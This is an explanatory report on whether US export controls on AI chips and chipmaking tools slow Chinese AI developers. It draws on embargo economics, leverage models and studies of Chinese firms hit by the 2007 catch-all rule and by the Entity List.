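# Whether export controls and model bans slow Chinese AI developers, and what past embargoes that backfired show

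## What has been restricted, and what would count as success or backfire?

Since October 2022 the United States has required a government licence to export the most advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, to China. For most of that time officials have refused licences by default. The Netherlands and Japan, which make many of the same machines, followed with similar rules. These rules are export controls, which require a company to get a licence before it sends listed goods, software or technology to a given country, buyer or use. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the US controls. Supporters think the controls have held Chinese AI developers back. Some opponents think they have achieved little, and others think they have made China's own industry stronger than it would have been.

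### The hardware and its makers

An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of simple calculations at once. The best-known ones are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia, which were first made for computer games. They suit AI because a model is a huge collection of numbers, and using one mostly involves multiplying grids of those numbers together. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), by Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, explains that a GPU's parallel design does this more efficiently than the central processor of an ordinary computer. Training a model means adjusting its numbers repeatedly until its answers improve, while running it requires new multiplications for every answer. Both need computing power, known as compute, so a developer with too few chips has to choose which of the two to cut back.

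More compute tends to produce better models, and the pattern is regular enough that researchers call it a scaling law. The historian Chris Miller writes in AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) that US officials were following this research before 2022. If the pattern held, whoever controlled the supply of the best chips would have some control over who could build the best models.

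Very few firms can supply the hardware. Nvidia and its American rival AMD design the leading chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. Chip designers use software from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens. Chip factories need machines from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, Tokyo Electron in Japan and ASML in the Netherlands. ASML is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on silicon and cost over $100 million each.

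High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacks of memory chips that sit beside each leading AI processor and feed it data. Without it, the processor would sit idle much of the time. *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide by Barath Harithas and Andreas Schumacher for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, puts 2023 HBM market shares at 53% for SK Hynix and 38% for Samsung, both South Korean, and 9% for the American firm Micron.

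China has its own firms at several of these steps. Huawei designs the Ascend AI chips, the partly state-owned SMIC manufactures chips, and CXMT makes memory. Neither SMIC nor CXMT can buy an EUV machine.

### How the rules work

The most familiar kind of control applies to goods. BIS lists controlled items with technical thresholds, and the main threshold for AI chips is based on total processing performance (TPP). TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that does 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second has a TPP of 16,000.

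The Entity List restricts exports to named organisations. Once BIS lists an organisation, suppliers need a licence to send it anything under US jurisdiction, however ordinary, as the law firm Akin Gump explains in *Commerce Adds Huawei, Its Non-US Affiliates Worldwide and Others*. Companies can easily get around a list of names by restructuring. In November 2020 Huawei sold its Honor business to a Chinese government consortium, BIS did not list the new owner's company, and Honor went back to working with American suppliers. *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, gives this as one of several such restructurings.

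End-use controls depend on what the buyer will do with the item. The same machine may be allowed into a Chinese factory that makes older chips but need a licence if it is bound for one that makes advanced processors. Harithas and Schumacher describe the result at SMIC, where an overhead track carried silicon wafers between an advanced factory and an older one next door, so the two worked as a single plant.

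A fourth instrument, the foreign direct product rule, extends US jurisdiction to goods that foreign companies make abroad with American technology, software or equipment. It lets an American agency bar a Taiwanese manufacturer from making chips for a Chinese customer. The legal commentary *United States Announces Export Controls* points out that every high-end chip has a direct or indirect connection to the United States, so the rule can reach almost any supplier.

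Controls on AI models are newer and more limited. In January 2025 BIS required licences to export the weights (trained parameters) of the most advanced closed American models. It then declined to enforce the wider rule that contained this control. People also use "model ban" to mean a government forbidding the use of Chinese models at home.

### From Huawei to rented chips

The current restrictions began in 2018, when US officials started privately pressing the Dutch government to stop ASML from selling EUV machines to SMIC. By Miller's account, SMIC would otherwise have received its first machine in 2019. *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019), a public rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), put Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates on the list from 16 May 2019, based on an indictment for evading sanctions on Iran. In 2020 BIS extended the foreign direct product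 rule to cover chips that anyone made for Huawei with American tools.

Controls aimed at AI itself date from 7 October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), lists licence requirements for high-performance chips, for goods bound for Chinese supercomputers and for tools bound for Chinese factories that make advanced chips. Americans also needed a licence to help such factories.

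Nvidia adapted its chips to the export rules, and BIS revised the rules in response. The 2022 rule covered only chips that exceeded limits on both processing speed and the speed of data exchange with other chips, so Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, versions of its best chips with slower links. In October 2023 BIS replaced the link-speed test with one for performance density, which is TPP divided by chip area. Nvidia then introduced the H20, which had less processing power but fast memory. In December 2024 BIS banned sales of current generations of HBM to China, tightened the rules on chipmaking tools and added 140 more organisations to the Entity List.

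On 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme. It exempted 18 partner countries, capped the computing power that most others could buy, and kept the presumption that licences for China would be refused. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Since November 2023, exporters have also needed a licence to supply AI chips to companies headquartered in China, even for use in another country. The bureau's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that this requirement still applied.

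Policy on individual chips then tightened and later loosened. In the spring of 2025 BIS required a licence for the H20, and in August it approved sales on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, its second-best AI chip, in return for a 25% payment. In January 2026 BIS replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips of that class. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) describes this change and the legal doubts about the payment. On paper the concession was large, since Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that it could shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times.

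The latest rule on remote access, which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires licences for chips in foreign data centres that rent significant compute to Chinese-headquartered firms. It also formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### What the controls are for

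Officials have given several aims for the controls, and not all of them can be judged by the same test. The October 2022 announcement focused on China's armed forces and police, and cited weapons of mass destruction, faster military decisions, autonomous weapons and human rights abuses. Three weeks earlier, President Biden's national security adviser had described a broader aim. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) said the United States used to be content to stay a couple of generations ahead, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. By April 2023 the stated aim was narrower again. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership*, Sullivan (2023) described "a small yard and high fence" around technology that could tilt the military balance, and rejected Beijing's phrase "technology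 blockade".

A thriving Chinese chatbot industry is not a failure if the aim is to deny technology to the military, but it might be if the aim is the largest possible American lead. Some in the American debate instead want Chinese firms to keep buying American chips so that they stay dependent on them. On that view, every chip Nvidia sells in China is a success, and a control that worked perfectly would be a mistake because it would end that dependence.

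Defenders of the controls mostly justify them as a way to delay China. *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a hawkish Washington think tank, says the aim is to raise China's costs and lengthen its timelines, and treats smuggling at high mark-ups as a sign that the controls are working. The argument has some force, but if shortages and smuggling both count as evidence that the controls work, it is hard to say what would count as evidence that they don't.

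Critics disagree about whether the controls are ineffective or also backfire. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that the controls are futile because chips leak through third countries, better algorithms reduce the need for chips, and the gains from AI depend increasingly on how widely people use it. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* suggests that the controls may be speeding up China's progress. Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell make both criticisms in CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*. They accept that the controls set China back briefly, but call them a short-term palliative and warn that the controls set off an all-out state effort that could end with Chinese firms leapfrogging Western ones.

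### Four outcomes

Much of the disagreement comes from people using "Chinese progress in AI" to mean different things. It can mean the ability to make advanced chips, the amount of compute Chinese developers can use, the quality of their models, or the market share Chinese suppliers hold at home and abroad.

One of these outcomes can easily occur without the others. A country that cannot make good chips can still import, smuggle or rent them, so weak chipmaking need not mean little compute. A developer with little compute can still build a strong model if its methods are efficient, but may then lack the chips to serve it to many users. Miller judged in July 2025 that the controls had badly hurt Chinese chipmaking and left Chinese firms with almost no part in building AI data centres abroad, but had not seriously slowed the improvement of Chinese models.

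Market share is the most misleading of the four measures, because it can rise while the others get worse. Suppose, hypothetically, that Chinese developers would buy 2 million foreign AI chips and 200,000 domestic ones of equal quality without controls, but buy 500,000 of each with them. Domestic makers' share of the market rises from 9% to 50%, and they sell two and a half times as many chips, but developers get less than half the compute they would have had. Critics of the controls could correctly cite the domestic makers' growth, and defenders could correctly cite the lost compute.

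### Compared with what?

The effect of the controls on any one of these outcomes is its level with the controls minus the level it would have reached at the same date without them. Nobody can observe that second level, the counterfactual, so every claim about the controls' effect depends on an estimate of it, usually an unstated one.

People usually judge the controls by what has changed since 2022, which is misleading because China was already trying to make its own chips. Its national chip investment fund dates from 2014 and its Made in China 2025 plan from 2015, so some of the growth since the controls would have happened anyway. Miller considers the growth China lost more important. He thinks that with EUV machines from 2019 and the state money that would have followed, SMIC would have become the world's second-largest maker of advanced AI chips, behind TSMC. This is conjecture, and a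 sceptic could reply that Chinese developers with free access to Nvidia's chips would have had little reason to buy SMIC's. But it shows how an industry can grow fast and still be much smaller than it would have been without the controls.

People who think the controls failed most often cite DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap and capable model startled investors in January 2025. DeepSeek trained the model on H800s, chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rules. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) takes the episode as evidence of gaps in the controls. That seems right in the narrow sense that a model trained on permitted chips is weak evidence of what a ban on those chips would do, but the episode does count against the controls as officials wrote them.

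Shortages in China are equally weak proof that the controls have succeeded. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", and he was in a position to know. But shortages have other causes too. High-bandwidth memory is scarce everywhere, as ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) notes. Media reports that Miller cites suggest that up to 80% of China's AI chips may have been sitting idle, which points to bad management as well as scarcity. After the United States allowed sales of the H200 to China, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in April 2026 that Nvidia had sold none because Beijing would not let Chinese firms buy them, according to the newsletter Eye on China's *Where Are They Now*. Whether the American controls caused that shortage depends on whether Beijing would have blocked the purchases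 if the controls had never existed.

A restriction backfires if Y₁ is greater than Y₀, meaning the target ends up more capable or more competitive than it would have been without the restriction. If the two are about equal, the restriction was merely ineffective. Anyone claiming backfire also has to specify an outcome and a date, since controls could cut China's compute in 2026 and still leave it with a stronger chip industry in 2035. Damage to American companies is a drawback of the policy, but it contributes to a backfire only if it makes their Chinese rivals more competitive.

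Evidence that the controls are ineffective does not show that they backfire. Smuggling, shell companies and rented data centres can at best give Chinese developers back the compute that the controls took away, leaving the controls with almost no effect. The controls backfire only if they prompt investment, learning or something else that would not otherwise have happened, and that outweighs the loss.

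## Why can the same embargo weaken a country or strengthen its industry?

Most embargoes both weaken a country and strengthen its industry, because they cut off a foreign product that some domestic companies use and others compete with. Chip export controls can hurt Chinese AI developers such as DeepSeek, which want the best chips they can get, while helping chipmakers such as Huawei and SMIC, which benefit if those developers can't buy elsewhere. The overall effect on the country depends on how much of the lost supply domestic makers can replace, and how soon.

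### How an embargo does harm

An embargo does its most direct harm by depriving a country of an input. A developer with fewer chips trains smaller models, runs fewer experiments or serves fewer users. Substitutes reduce the harm, often by more than outsiders expect. In 2022 some economists predicted that losing Russian gas would cut Germany's GDP by up to 12%, while others expected firms to find substitutes and the country to suffer only a mild recession. Russia cut off the gas and German GDP barely shrank, as Mohr and Trebesch (2025) recount in their survey *Geoeconomics*. Germany could buy gas from other suppliers, but a factory that wants an EUV machine can only buy it from ASML. *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025) uses these machines as an example, explaining that withholding them gives power over China only until China can buy or build a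 close substitute.

Substitutes also tend to cost more. Without EUV, a factory can still print fine circuits by exposing each layer several times on an older machine, but this takes longer and spoils more chips. A developer can link many weak chips together to match a few strong ones, but this uses more electricity and engineering time. These workarounds leave less money for the next product.

Trade carries knowledge as well as goods. The Foreign Policy Association (2025) lists learning from business partners among the ways knowledge crosses borders, and describes strong evidence that such flows raise productivity. Chipmaking relies heavily on this learning, because the companies that sell the machines also send engineers to install, tune and repair them. The October 2022 rules directly restricted this help by requiring Americans to get a licence before assisting advanced Chinese factories.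 A factory that keeps its machines but loses the maker's engineers has to solve the problems those engineers used to handle.

An embargo can divert a country's limited number of experts in precision optics or chip design from inventing new things to copying machines that used to be for sale. During the five years they spend copying a machine, they may well file patents, and their employers will report higher research spending. This harm is the easiest to miss because innovation statistics can rise even as the country spends more and ends up with less.

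### How an embargo builds an industry

A new chipmaker often has a working product that nobody wants because a better one is on sale. Switching to an unfamiliar chip means rewriting software and putting up with bugs, and a developer who can buy from Nvidia has no reason to bother. If an embargo cuts off Nvidia's chips, the same developer becomes much more willing to tolerate these problems. The Napoleonic blockade sheltered French cotton spinners in a similar way by keeping out British yarn.

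Customers' orders also help a chipmaker improve. With each batch, engineers trace defects and adjust the process, so a larger share of the chips work. Chip software improves similarly, as more users find more of its faults. An embargo that diverts sales to domestic makers can therefore lower their costs as well as raise their income, provided that their factories have the machines to produce more.

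Scarcity also makes it more profitable to invent substitutes for an input. Mohr and Trebesch cite research showing that China's own restrictions on exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, led to innovation and lasting productivity growth in the foreign industries that relied on them.

Researchers can also respond by learning to use less of the scarce input. Brookings has suggested that the chip controls may be speeding up Chinese progress in this way, an argument that *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) summarises as engineers being forced to use limited compute more efficiently. This seems a weaker route to backfire than building a chip industry, because efficient methods spread quickly, particularly when their inventors publish them, and an American lab with ten times as many chips can use them too. They reduce the effect of the shortage without necessarily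 closing the gap.

Finally, an embargo can align companies' interests with their government's. Before 2022 Beijing wanted self-sufficiency, while Chinese internet companies mostly wanted good chips at a low price. *Power and Resilience* (Kooi, 2024) explains why such a conflict is normal. A firm that builds capacity at home makes the whole country harder to coerce, but nobody pays it for that benefit, so firms invest too little and governments have to subsidize the rest. A foreign embargo gives firms a motive to support domestic chips at no cost to the government. Buyers who would have resisted an order to use Chinese chips now want those chips to be good. Jack Whitney, Matthew Schleich and William Alan Reinsch of CSIS call one result "design-out", meaning that buyers redesign their products to do without American parts. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* summarizes their warning that this could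 make the controls a weaker barrier over the longer term.

### A worked example

This made-up example shows why so much depends on factories. Suppose that Chinese buyers spend $40 billion a year on AI chips, and that foreign suppliers hold 90% of the market. Every supplier has a gross margin of 50%, so it keeps half of its revenue after paying to make the chips. A research programme that would keep domestic makers competitive costs $4 billion a year.

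Before any embargo, domestic makers sell $4 billion of chips and earn a gross profit of $2 billion. That pays for half of the research programme, so no sensible private investor would fund it. Then an embargo cuts off foreign chips. If domestic makers can meet all the demand, they sell $40 billion of chips and earn $20 billion, five times what the programme costs. If their factories can supply only $10 billion of chips, they earn $5 billion, and buyers get only a quarter of the chips they used to.

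The table adds the case in which foreign governments restrict chipmaking equipment but not chips. It assumes that equipment controls cap domestic output at $10 billion, that domestic makers can otherwise expand freely, and that prices stay the same. It also assumes that domestic chips are as good as foreign ones, which is generous to domestic makers.

| Policy | Domestic sales | Domestic gross profit | Left after research | Chips that buyers get |
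|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | $4 billion | $2 billion | −$2 billion | $40 billion |
| Equipment controls only | $4 billion | $2 billion | −$2 billion | $40 billion |
| Chip controls only | $40 billion | $20 billion | $16 billion | $40 billion |
| Both | $10 billion | $5 billion | $1 billion | $10 billion |

Chip controls create demand for Chinese substitutes, while equipment controls limit how many can be made. Chip controls alone are the worst policy in the table for Washington, because once the factories exist, Chinese buyers have lost nothing and Chinese makers are $18 billion a year better off. Equipment controls alone change nothing today, since domestic makers can't sell even the $10 billion that the cap allows, but they remove China's ability to respond later. Timing therefore matters a good deal, because if chip controls are working while equipment controls can still be evaded,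 domestic makers gain customers and can still get the machines to supply them.

Even with both controls in place, the research programme now pays for itself. When equipment controls limit sales to $10 billion, makers have $1 billion left after research costs, instead of $16 billion. The programme breaks even at $8 billion of sales, a fifth of the old market, so equipment controls would have to keep output below that level to remove the commercial case for it.

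The effect on profit is less certain if prices and costs can change. Buyers who can't get $30 billion of chips will pay more for the ones they can get. If the price rises by half, output that used to sell for $10 billion sells for $15 billion, still costs $5 billion to make, and yields a gross profit of $10 billion. But poor equipment makes chips more expensive to produce. If production costs 80% of the original price instead of 50%, sales of $10 billion yield a gross profit of only $2 billion, the same as domestic makers earned before the embargo. Tight equipment controls therefore reduce the number of chips, but could either raise or lower the profits of the companies that make them.

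The Chinese state could also have covered the $2 billion shortfall without an embargo. To the extent that it would have done so, the embargo changed who pays for the research programme but did not create it.

### Leverage in the formal models

Some of the American debate is about leverage, the ability to make China do something by threatening to cut it off. The IMF (2026) traces the academic study of leverage to Albert Hirschman's 1945 book on how Nazi Germany arranged its economy to maximise its hold over its neighbours. In recent models, V₁ is what a country gets if it meets a dominant power's demands and keeps access to that power's goods, before subtracting what it loses by meeting the demands. V₀ is what it gets if it refuses and loses access. The most the dominant power can extract is V₁ − V₀, because the country would refuse rather than give up more.

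Domestic substitutes raise V₀, so every improvement in Huawei's chips reduces American leverage. In *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics*, Clayton and colleagues point out that a target reduces this leverage both after a cut-off, by rearranging its supplies, and before one, by starting to move production home when it sees the threat coming. Offers of help do much less to provoke these responses, because they make cooperation more attractive without making refusal worse.

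*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) gives the fullest treatment of this question. In its model, governments first choose their subsidies and trade restrictions, and the dominant power then makes threats. The model assumes economies of scale, so one system that everyone uses works better than several small ones. Countries therefore lose by leaving the shared system, which gives the dominant power its leverage. In the simplest version, about financial services, every other country subsidises a home alternative and restricts the dominant power's system until it has cut itself off completely. These countries all end up worse off than if there had been neither threats nor defences. The dominant power does better if it can commit to limiting its coercion, because other countries then have less reason to leave.

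In this model, a dominant supplier's leverage falls fastest when it first starts to lose market share. Clayton and colleagues stress that controlling 95% of an input gives far more power than controlling 85%. The standard formula for substitution between inputs gives a rough estimate of the difference. Assume an elasticity of substitution of three, meaning that a 1% rise in the relative price of foreign chips cuts their use relative to domestic ones by about 3%. Losing suppliers who account for 95% of spending then multiplies a buyer's costs by about 4.5, while losing 85% multiplies them by 2.6. Reducing the share from 50% to 40% lowers the multiplier only from 1.4 to 1.3. By this calculation, the first ten points of market share that Chinese chipmakers win reduce Washington's leverage much more than later ones. The formula assumes that the remaining suppliers can expand to meet demand, which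 equipment controls are designed to prevent.

A theory of threats may not fit the chip controls well. From 2022 to 2025 the United States was mostly not offering China chips in exchange for anything, and a government can extract little with a threat it has already carried out. The theory fits the H200 offer better, since Beijing's decision to keep its own firms from buying the chips looks a lot like the defensive restriction that the model predicts.

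*The Great Game* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models chip sales directly, with two rival powers that sell inputs to each other and finished products to everyone else. American chips sold to China earn a profit, but they also improve Chinese AI products, which other countries could turn to if Washington threatened them. Withholding the chips is worth the lost profit when Chinese and American AI products are close substitutes and the American ones are more attractive to begin with. If the products hardly compete, selling is the better policy. In the model, the AI industry's unit costs fall as its output grows, so restricting chips can weaken Chinese AI further by shrinking its scale. But because each country's chip supply is fixed, and AI firms use the two countries' chips in fixed proportions, an embargo in the model cannot make China's chip industry grow. The model is therefore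 little help in judging whether chip controls backfire that way.

John Sturm Becko and Daniel O'Connor's model focuses on how governments use industrial and trade policy in peacetime to shape the leverage they will have in a later conflict. *Optimal Tariffs with Geopolitical Alignment* (Becko, Grossman and Helpman, 2025) describes the model's baseline version, in which a dominant power tries to influence a single partner. That power's best punishment is to end all trade, and its best reward is the smallest trade subsidy that secures the behaviour it wants. Partial controls that stay in place whatever China does are neither the best punishment nor the best reward in this model.

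Kooi's model comes closest to an argument against controls in peacetime. Two countries bargain over a prize, and either can walk away, which leads to a costly conflict. Each makes irreversible investments before the bargaining starts, and each government can commit in advance to different trade taxes for peace and for conflict. A government can then weaken an adversary by keeping trade barriers low in peace and raising them in conflict, so that the adversary has more to lose. Kooi's example is Russia selling gas cheaply so that Germany invests in energy-intensive industry that loses value once the gas stops. The case for keeping Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia follows the same logic. But the baseline model treats conflict as a costly shock, and only an extension covers who would win. Chips sold in peacetime keep working during a conflict, which matters a great deal if the controls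 are meant to limit Chinese military power.

*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that models of this kind need to allow for innovation in the target country. If controls prompt such innovation, they reduce the leverage of the country that imposed them and give both sides more reason to separate further.

None of this matters much to an official who wants a lead and has no plans to bargain with it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) gives a simple formula for how long a follower takes to catch up:

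T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

Here G is the size of the gap, a is the speed at which the follower's own research closes it, and δ is the rate at which knowledge spreads from the leader. Suppose, for illustration, that the follower's own research alone would close the gap in 24 months, and that diffusion closes another 5% of the remaining gap each month. Catching up then takes 15.8 months. An embargo that halves diffusion raises this to 18.8 months, but if it also leads the follower to do about a quarter more research of its own, the time returns to about 15.8 months. The embargo could instead slow that research, since AI researchers need chips to run experiments, and catching up would then take longer than 18.8 months.

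### What each side should expect to see

Both sides should expect a loss at first, because foreign chips stop arriving soon after a rule takes effect, while a chip factory takes years to build. They disagree about how long the loss lasts. Suppose the $40 billion market would have grown by 20% a year without an embargo, and domestic output starts at $4 billion. If domestic output grows by 50% a year, it takes a little over ten years to reach the amount Chinese buyers would have had without the embargo. At 30% a year, it takes nearly 29 years.

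Domestic chipmakers boom whether an embargo weakens the country or strengthens its industry, so rising sales, research budgets and patent filings at Chinese chipmakers are weak evidence for either outcome. They should catch up with foreign rivals only if the controls backfire. In that case, costs should fall as output rises, and the industry should grow faster than its trend before the controls and faster than similar industries that the controls did not touch. If the controls mainly harm China, domestic chips should stay expensive for their performance, buyers should have less compute than they would have had without the controls, and output should stall wherever production needs a machine that China can't import. Chip design, software and older kinds of chip could still grow quickly.

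Exports to buyers who could have Nvidia's chips instead would be especially good evidence that Huawei's have become competitive, because the embargo guarantees Huawei customers only in China. A lack of exports is weaker evidence that they aren't competitive while Chinese factories can't even supply the home market. Another good test is whether Chinese developers stay with domestic chips when American ones become available again, although it doesn't work when Beijing decides for them.

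An embargo should affect firms that lose an input differently from firms that make a substitute for it, so averages across a whole economy can hide both effects. Buyers should import less and may sell less, even if they do more research to cope. Suppliers of substitutes should gain customers and concentrate their research on the restricted product. Testing this requires data that separate the two groups, which Liu and colleagues assembled for Chinese firms affected by a 2007 US rule.

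## What happened to Chinese firms that earlier US controls hit?

Chinese firms that lost access to certain American goods in 2007 later did more research and filed more patents. Firms that the United States named individually on the Entity List seem to have fared much worse. By one estimate, they lost more than half their revenue. Economists disagree about whether they responded by doing more research, less, or about the same amount.

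### The 2007 rule

In June 2007 the US Bureau of Industry and Security introduced the China Military Catch-All Rule, which required licences for some industrial goods, such as lathes, lasers and navigation instruments, when the exporter knew or should have known that they were for military use in China. The bureau said in *Revisions and Clarification of Export and Reexport Controls* (2007) that it aimed to help civilian trade while blocking exports that would strengthen China's armed forces. But American exporters often couldn't tell which Chinese companies had military ties. According to Liu and colleagues, many avoided any sale that might expose them to legal risk, so the rule affected more sales than it formally covered.

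The rule is useful to economists because BIS removed some goods from its draft. The 2006 draft covered 77 categories and drew 57 public comments, according to Borman's *Final Revisions to Export Controls for the People's Republic of China (PRC)* (2007), a Commerce Department presentation. Officials then looked at each item's military uses, how much of it American firms exported and whether other countries sold it, and they dropped 18 categories, leaving 59. Liu and colleagues compared Chinese manufacturers that had imported any of the 59 before 2007 with those that had imported some of the 18 but none of the 59. Their data cover about 10,400 firms from 2000 to 2013.

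They needed the second group because a before-and-after comparison can mislead badly. Huawei's R&D spending grew more slowly after the US added it to the Entity List in 2019. According to figures in Hayakawa and Yang's *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (2025), it rose from 59.6 billion yuan in 2015 to 101.5 billion in 2018, or about 19% a year, and from 131.6 billion in 2019 to 161.5 billion in 2022, or about 7% a year. Taken alone, the increase after 2019 could look like a response to American pressure. The slowdown doesn't prove the listing hurt Huawei's research either, since few companies can raise spending by 19% a year for long.

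Difference-in-differences uses similar firms that escaped a policy to estimate what would have happened without it:

Effect = (T₁ − T₀) − (C₁ − C₀)

T is the average for the affected firms, C is the average for the comparison firms, and 0 and 1 stand for before and after the policy. Suppose that 32% of the firms that imported controlled goods did research before 2007 and 45% did afterwards, while the share among comparison firms rose from 30% to 39.4%. The affected firms' share rose by 13 points, but 9.4 points of that would probably have happened anyway, so the estimated effect is 3.6 points. These shares are illustrative, but Liu and colleagues did find an effect of 3.6 points.

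The method assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule. Researchers can't check this directly, so they usually test whether the groups moved together beforehand. Liu and colleagues found no earlier divergence in research or patents. Their full model also accounts for each firm's permanent traits, events that affected a whole county in a given year, and each firm's sales growth and research record before 2007.

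Relative to the comparison firms, the affected firms' imports of controlled goods from the United States fell by 89.5%. Their imports of these goods from all countries fell by 55.4%, so other suppliers did not fill the gap. R&D spending rose by 49.1%, patent applications by 41.3% and the number of active inventors by 30.4%. Patents related to the controlled goods rose by 65.1%, but patents in other fields also rose by 41.6%, so the firms were doing more than replacing the goods they had lost. Their sales and capital were slightly lower than they would otherwise have been, by 3.4% and 5.7% respectively.

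### How solid the 2007 results are

Part of the fall in imports is probably an artefact of how the study sorted firms. A firm counted as affected if it had bought any controlled goods before 2007. Many of these goods are machines that last for years, so some buyers would not have bought again after 2006 even without the rule. The comparison firms had bought none before 2007, so their purchases couldn't fall. Liu and colleagues also compared products instead of firms, which largely avoids this problem. Imports of controlled products again fell relative to the dropped ones, but with only 77 products the estimates were imprecise, and none was significant at the usual 5% level.

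The 49.1% rise in R&D mostly reflects more firms doing research, and it doesn't measure growth in the total number of yuan spent. Liu and colleagues measured spending on a scale that resembles a logarithm but can handle zeros, and on that scale, going from no research to a little counts as a large increase. If the firms that started doing research spent about as much as those already doing it, they account for roughly two-thirds of the estimated increase.

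Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis in two other ways. When they paired each affected firm with a very similar one, patents still rose, but the rise in R&D was no longer distinguishable from zero. When they reweighted the comparison firms to match the affected firms' earlier path, the estimated amount of R&D still rose, but the increase in total patents was no longer significant. Only the increases in patents related to the controlled goods and in the number of active inventors held in both checks.

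The two groups also worked in different industries, which could explain part of the result but probably not all of it. The 59 controlled categories include computers, telephone switches and radio equipment, while the 18 dropped ones include textile machinery and laboratory reagents. Hayakawa and Yang cite research showing that makers of computers and telecoms equipment led China's patent boom between 2007 and 2011 and were especially prone to patenting for strategic reasons. Importers of controlled goods might therefore have filed more patents whatever BIS did. But patents still rose in the comparison of paired firms, which allows for separate industry trends.

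Chinese firms that made the same kinds of goods as the ones BIS had restricted produced more related patents after the controls. Liu and colleagues compared 1,321 companies that sold such goods to affected importers with 677 that sold dropped goods to comparison importers. Related patents in the first group more than quadrupled, from an average of about one per company every 50 years to one every 11 years. That is fewer than 100 extra patents a year across all 1,321 companies. Their R&D spending and their patents in other fields did not change measurably, as one would expect if suppliers saw a gap in the market and redirected existing research towards it.

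Liu and colleagues had to identify these suppliers from tax invoices that begin in 2014, seven years after the rule. A company that developed a substitute for an American lathe and won a customer would appear in the 2014 records, while one that tried and failed might not. They chose the comparison suppliers in the same way, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the rule opened up new customers mainly for makers of controlled goods. The quadrupling is therefore good evidence that some Chinese suppliers replaced American ones, but weak evidence of how often those that tried succeeded.

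### Firms on the Entity List

The Entity List is much less targeted than the 2007 rule. *Technological Decoupling*, a World Bank working paper by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), identifies 182 listed Chinese firms with a sustained patent record in a global database. Its main estimates compare firms added to the list between 2013 and 2019 with unlisted firms in the same sector that had similar patent histories.

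Listed firms filed 9.9% fewer patents than they otherwise would have. The loss was 14.0% after Cao and colleagues adjusted for patent quality, which they measured by citations from later patents within three years of publication. They compared each patent's citations with the average for patents of the same year, technology and patent office, because some fields cite more than others and older patents have had longer to collect citations.

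After the US put firms on the list, only those that had previously worked with American inventors filed fewer patents. Firms without such partners filed as many, and on some measures more. Listed firms also named fewer American and European inventors on their patents and more from places such as Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Firms with the most patents in their industry suffered less. This suggests that losing American colleagues caused much of the decline, though firms with American partners may have differed in other ways, such as by relying more on American parts.

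The damage also spread to firms that BIS had not listed. Cao and colleagues found that unlisted Chinese firms filed fewer patents if they worked in the same technologies as important listed firms, or in technologies that built on those technologies. Unlisted firms whose inventions fed into the listed firms' technologies filed modestly more. This fits the distinction between buyers and makers of substitutes, although Cao and colleagues traced these links through patent citations, not purchase records.

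In *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) looked at company accounts instead. All three work at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. They estimate that listing cut revenue by 58%, employment by 33%, total assets by 36% and cash by 51%. Revenue was 35% lower after one year and 82% lower after five, although the five-year figure covers only firms listed before 2020. Listing had no significant effect on profit or on the solvency ratio, which measures a firm's ability to meet its debts.

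These losses are very large, but the sample gives some reason for caution. Of 1,227 listed Chinese organisations, only 149 had enough financial data to use. Each needed at least three years of accounts after listing, so the study excludes companies that collapsed quickly, and its finding on solvency covers only the survivors. The study may also overstate the losses, because Albertson and colleagues could not see whether firms had moved business to new, unlisted affiliates. A company that transfers its contracts to a sister firm appears to have shrunk, even if the combined business has lost nothing. Huawei's sale of Honor shows that large-scale restructuring does happen, though no one knows how much of the 58% it could explain.

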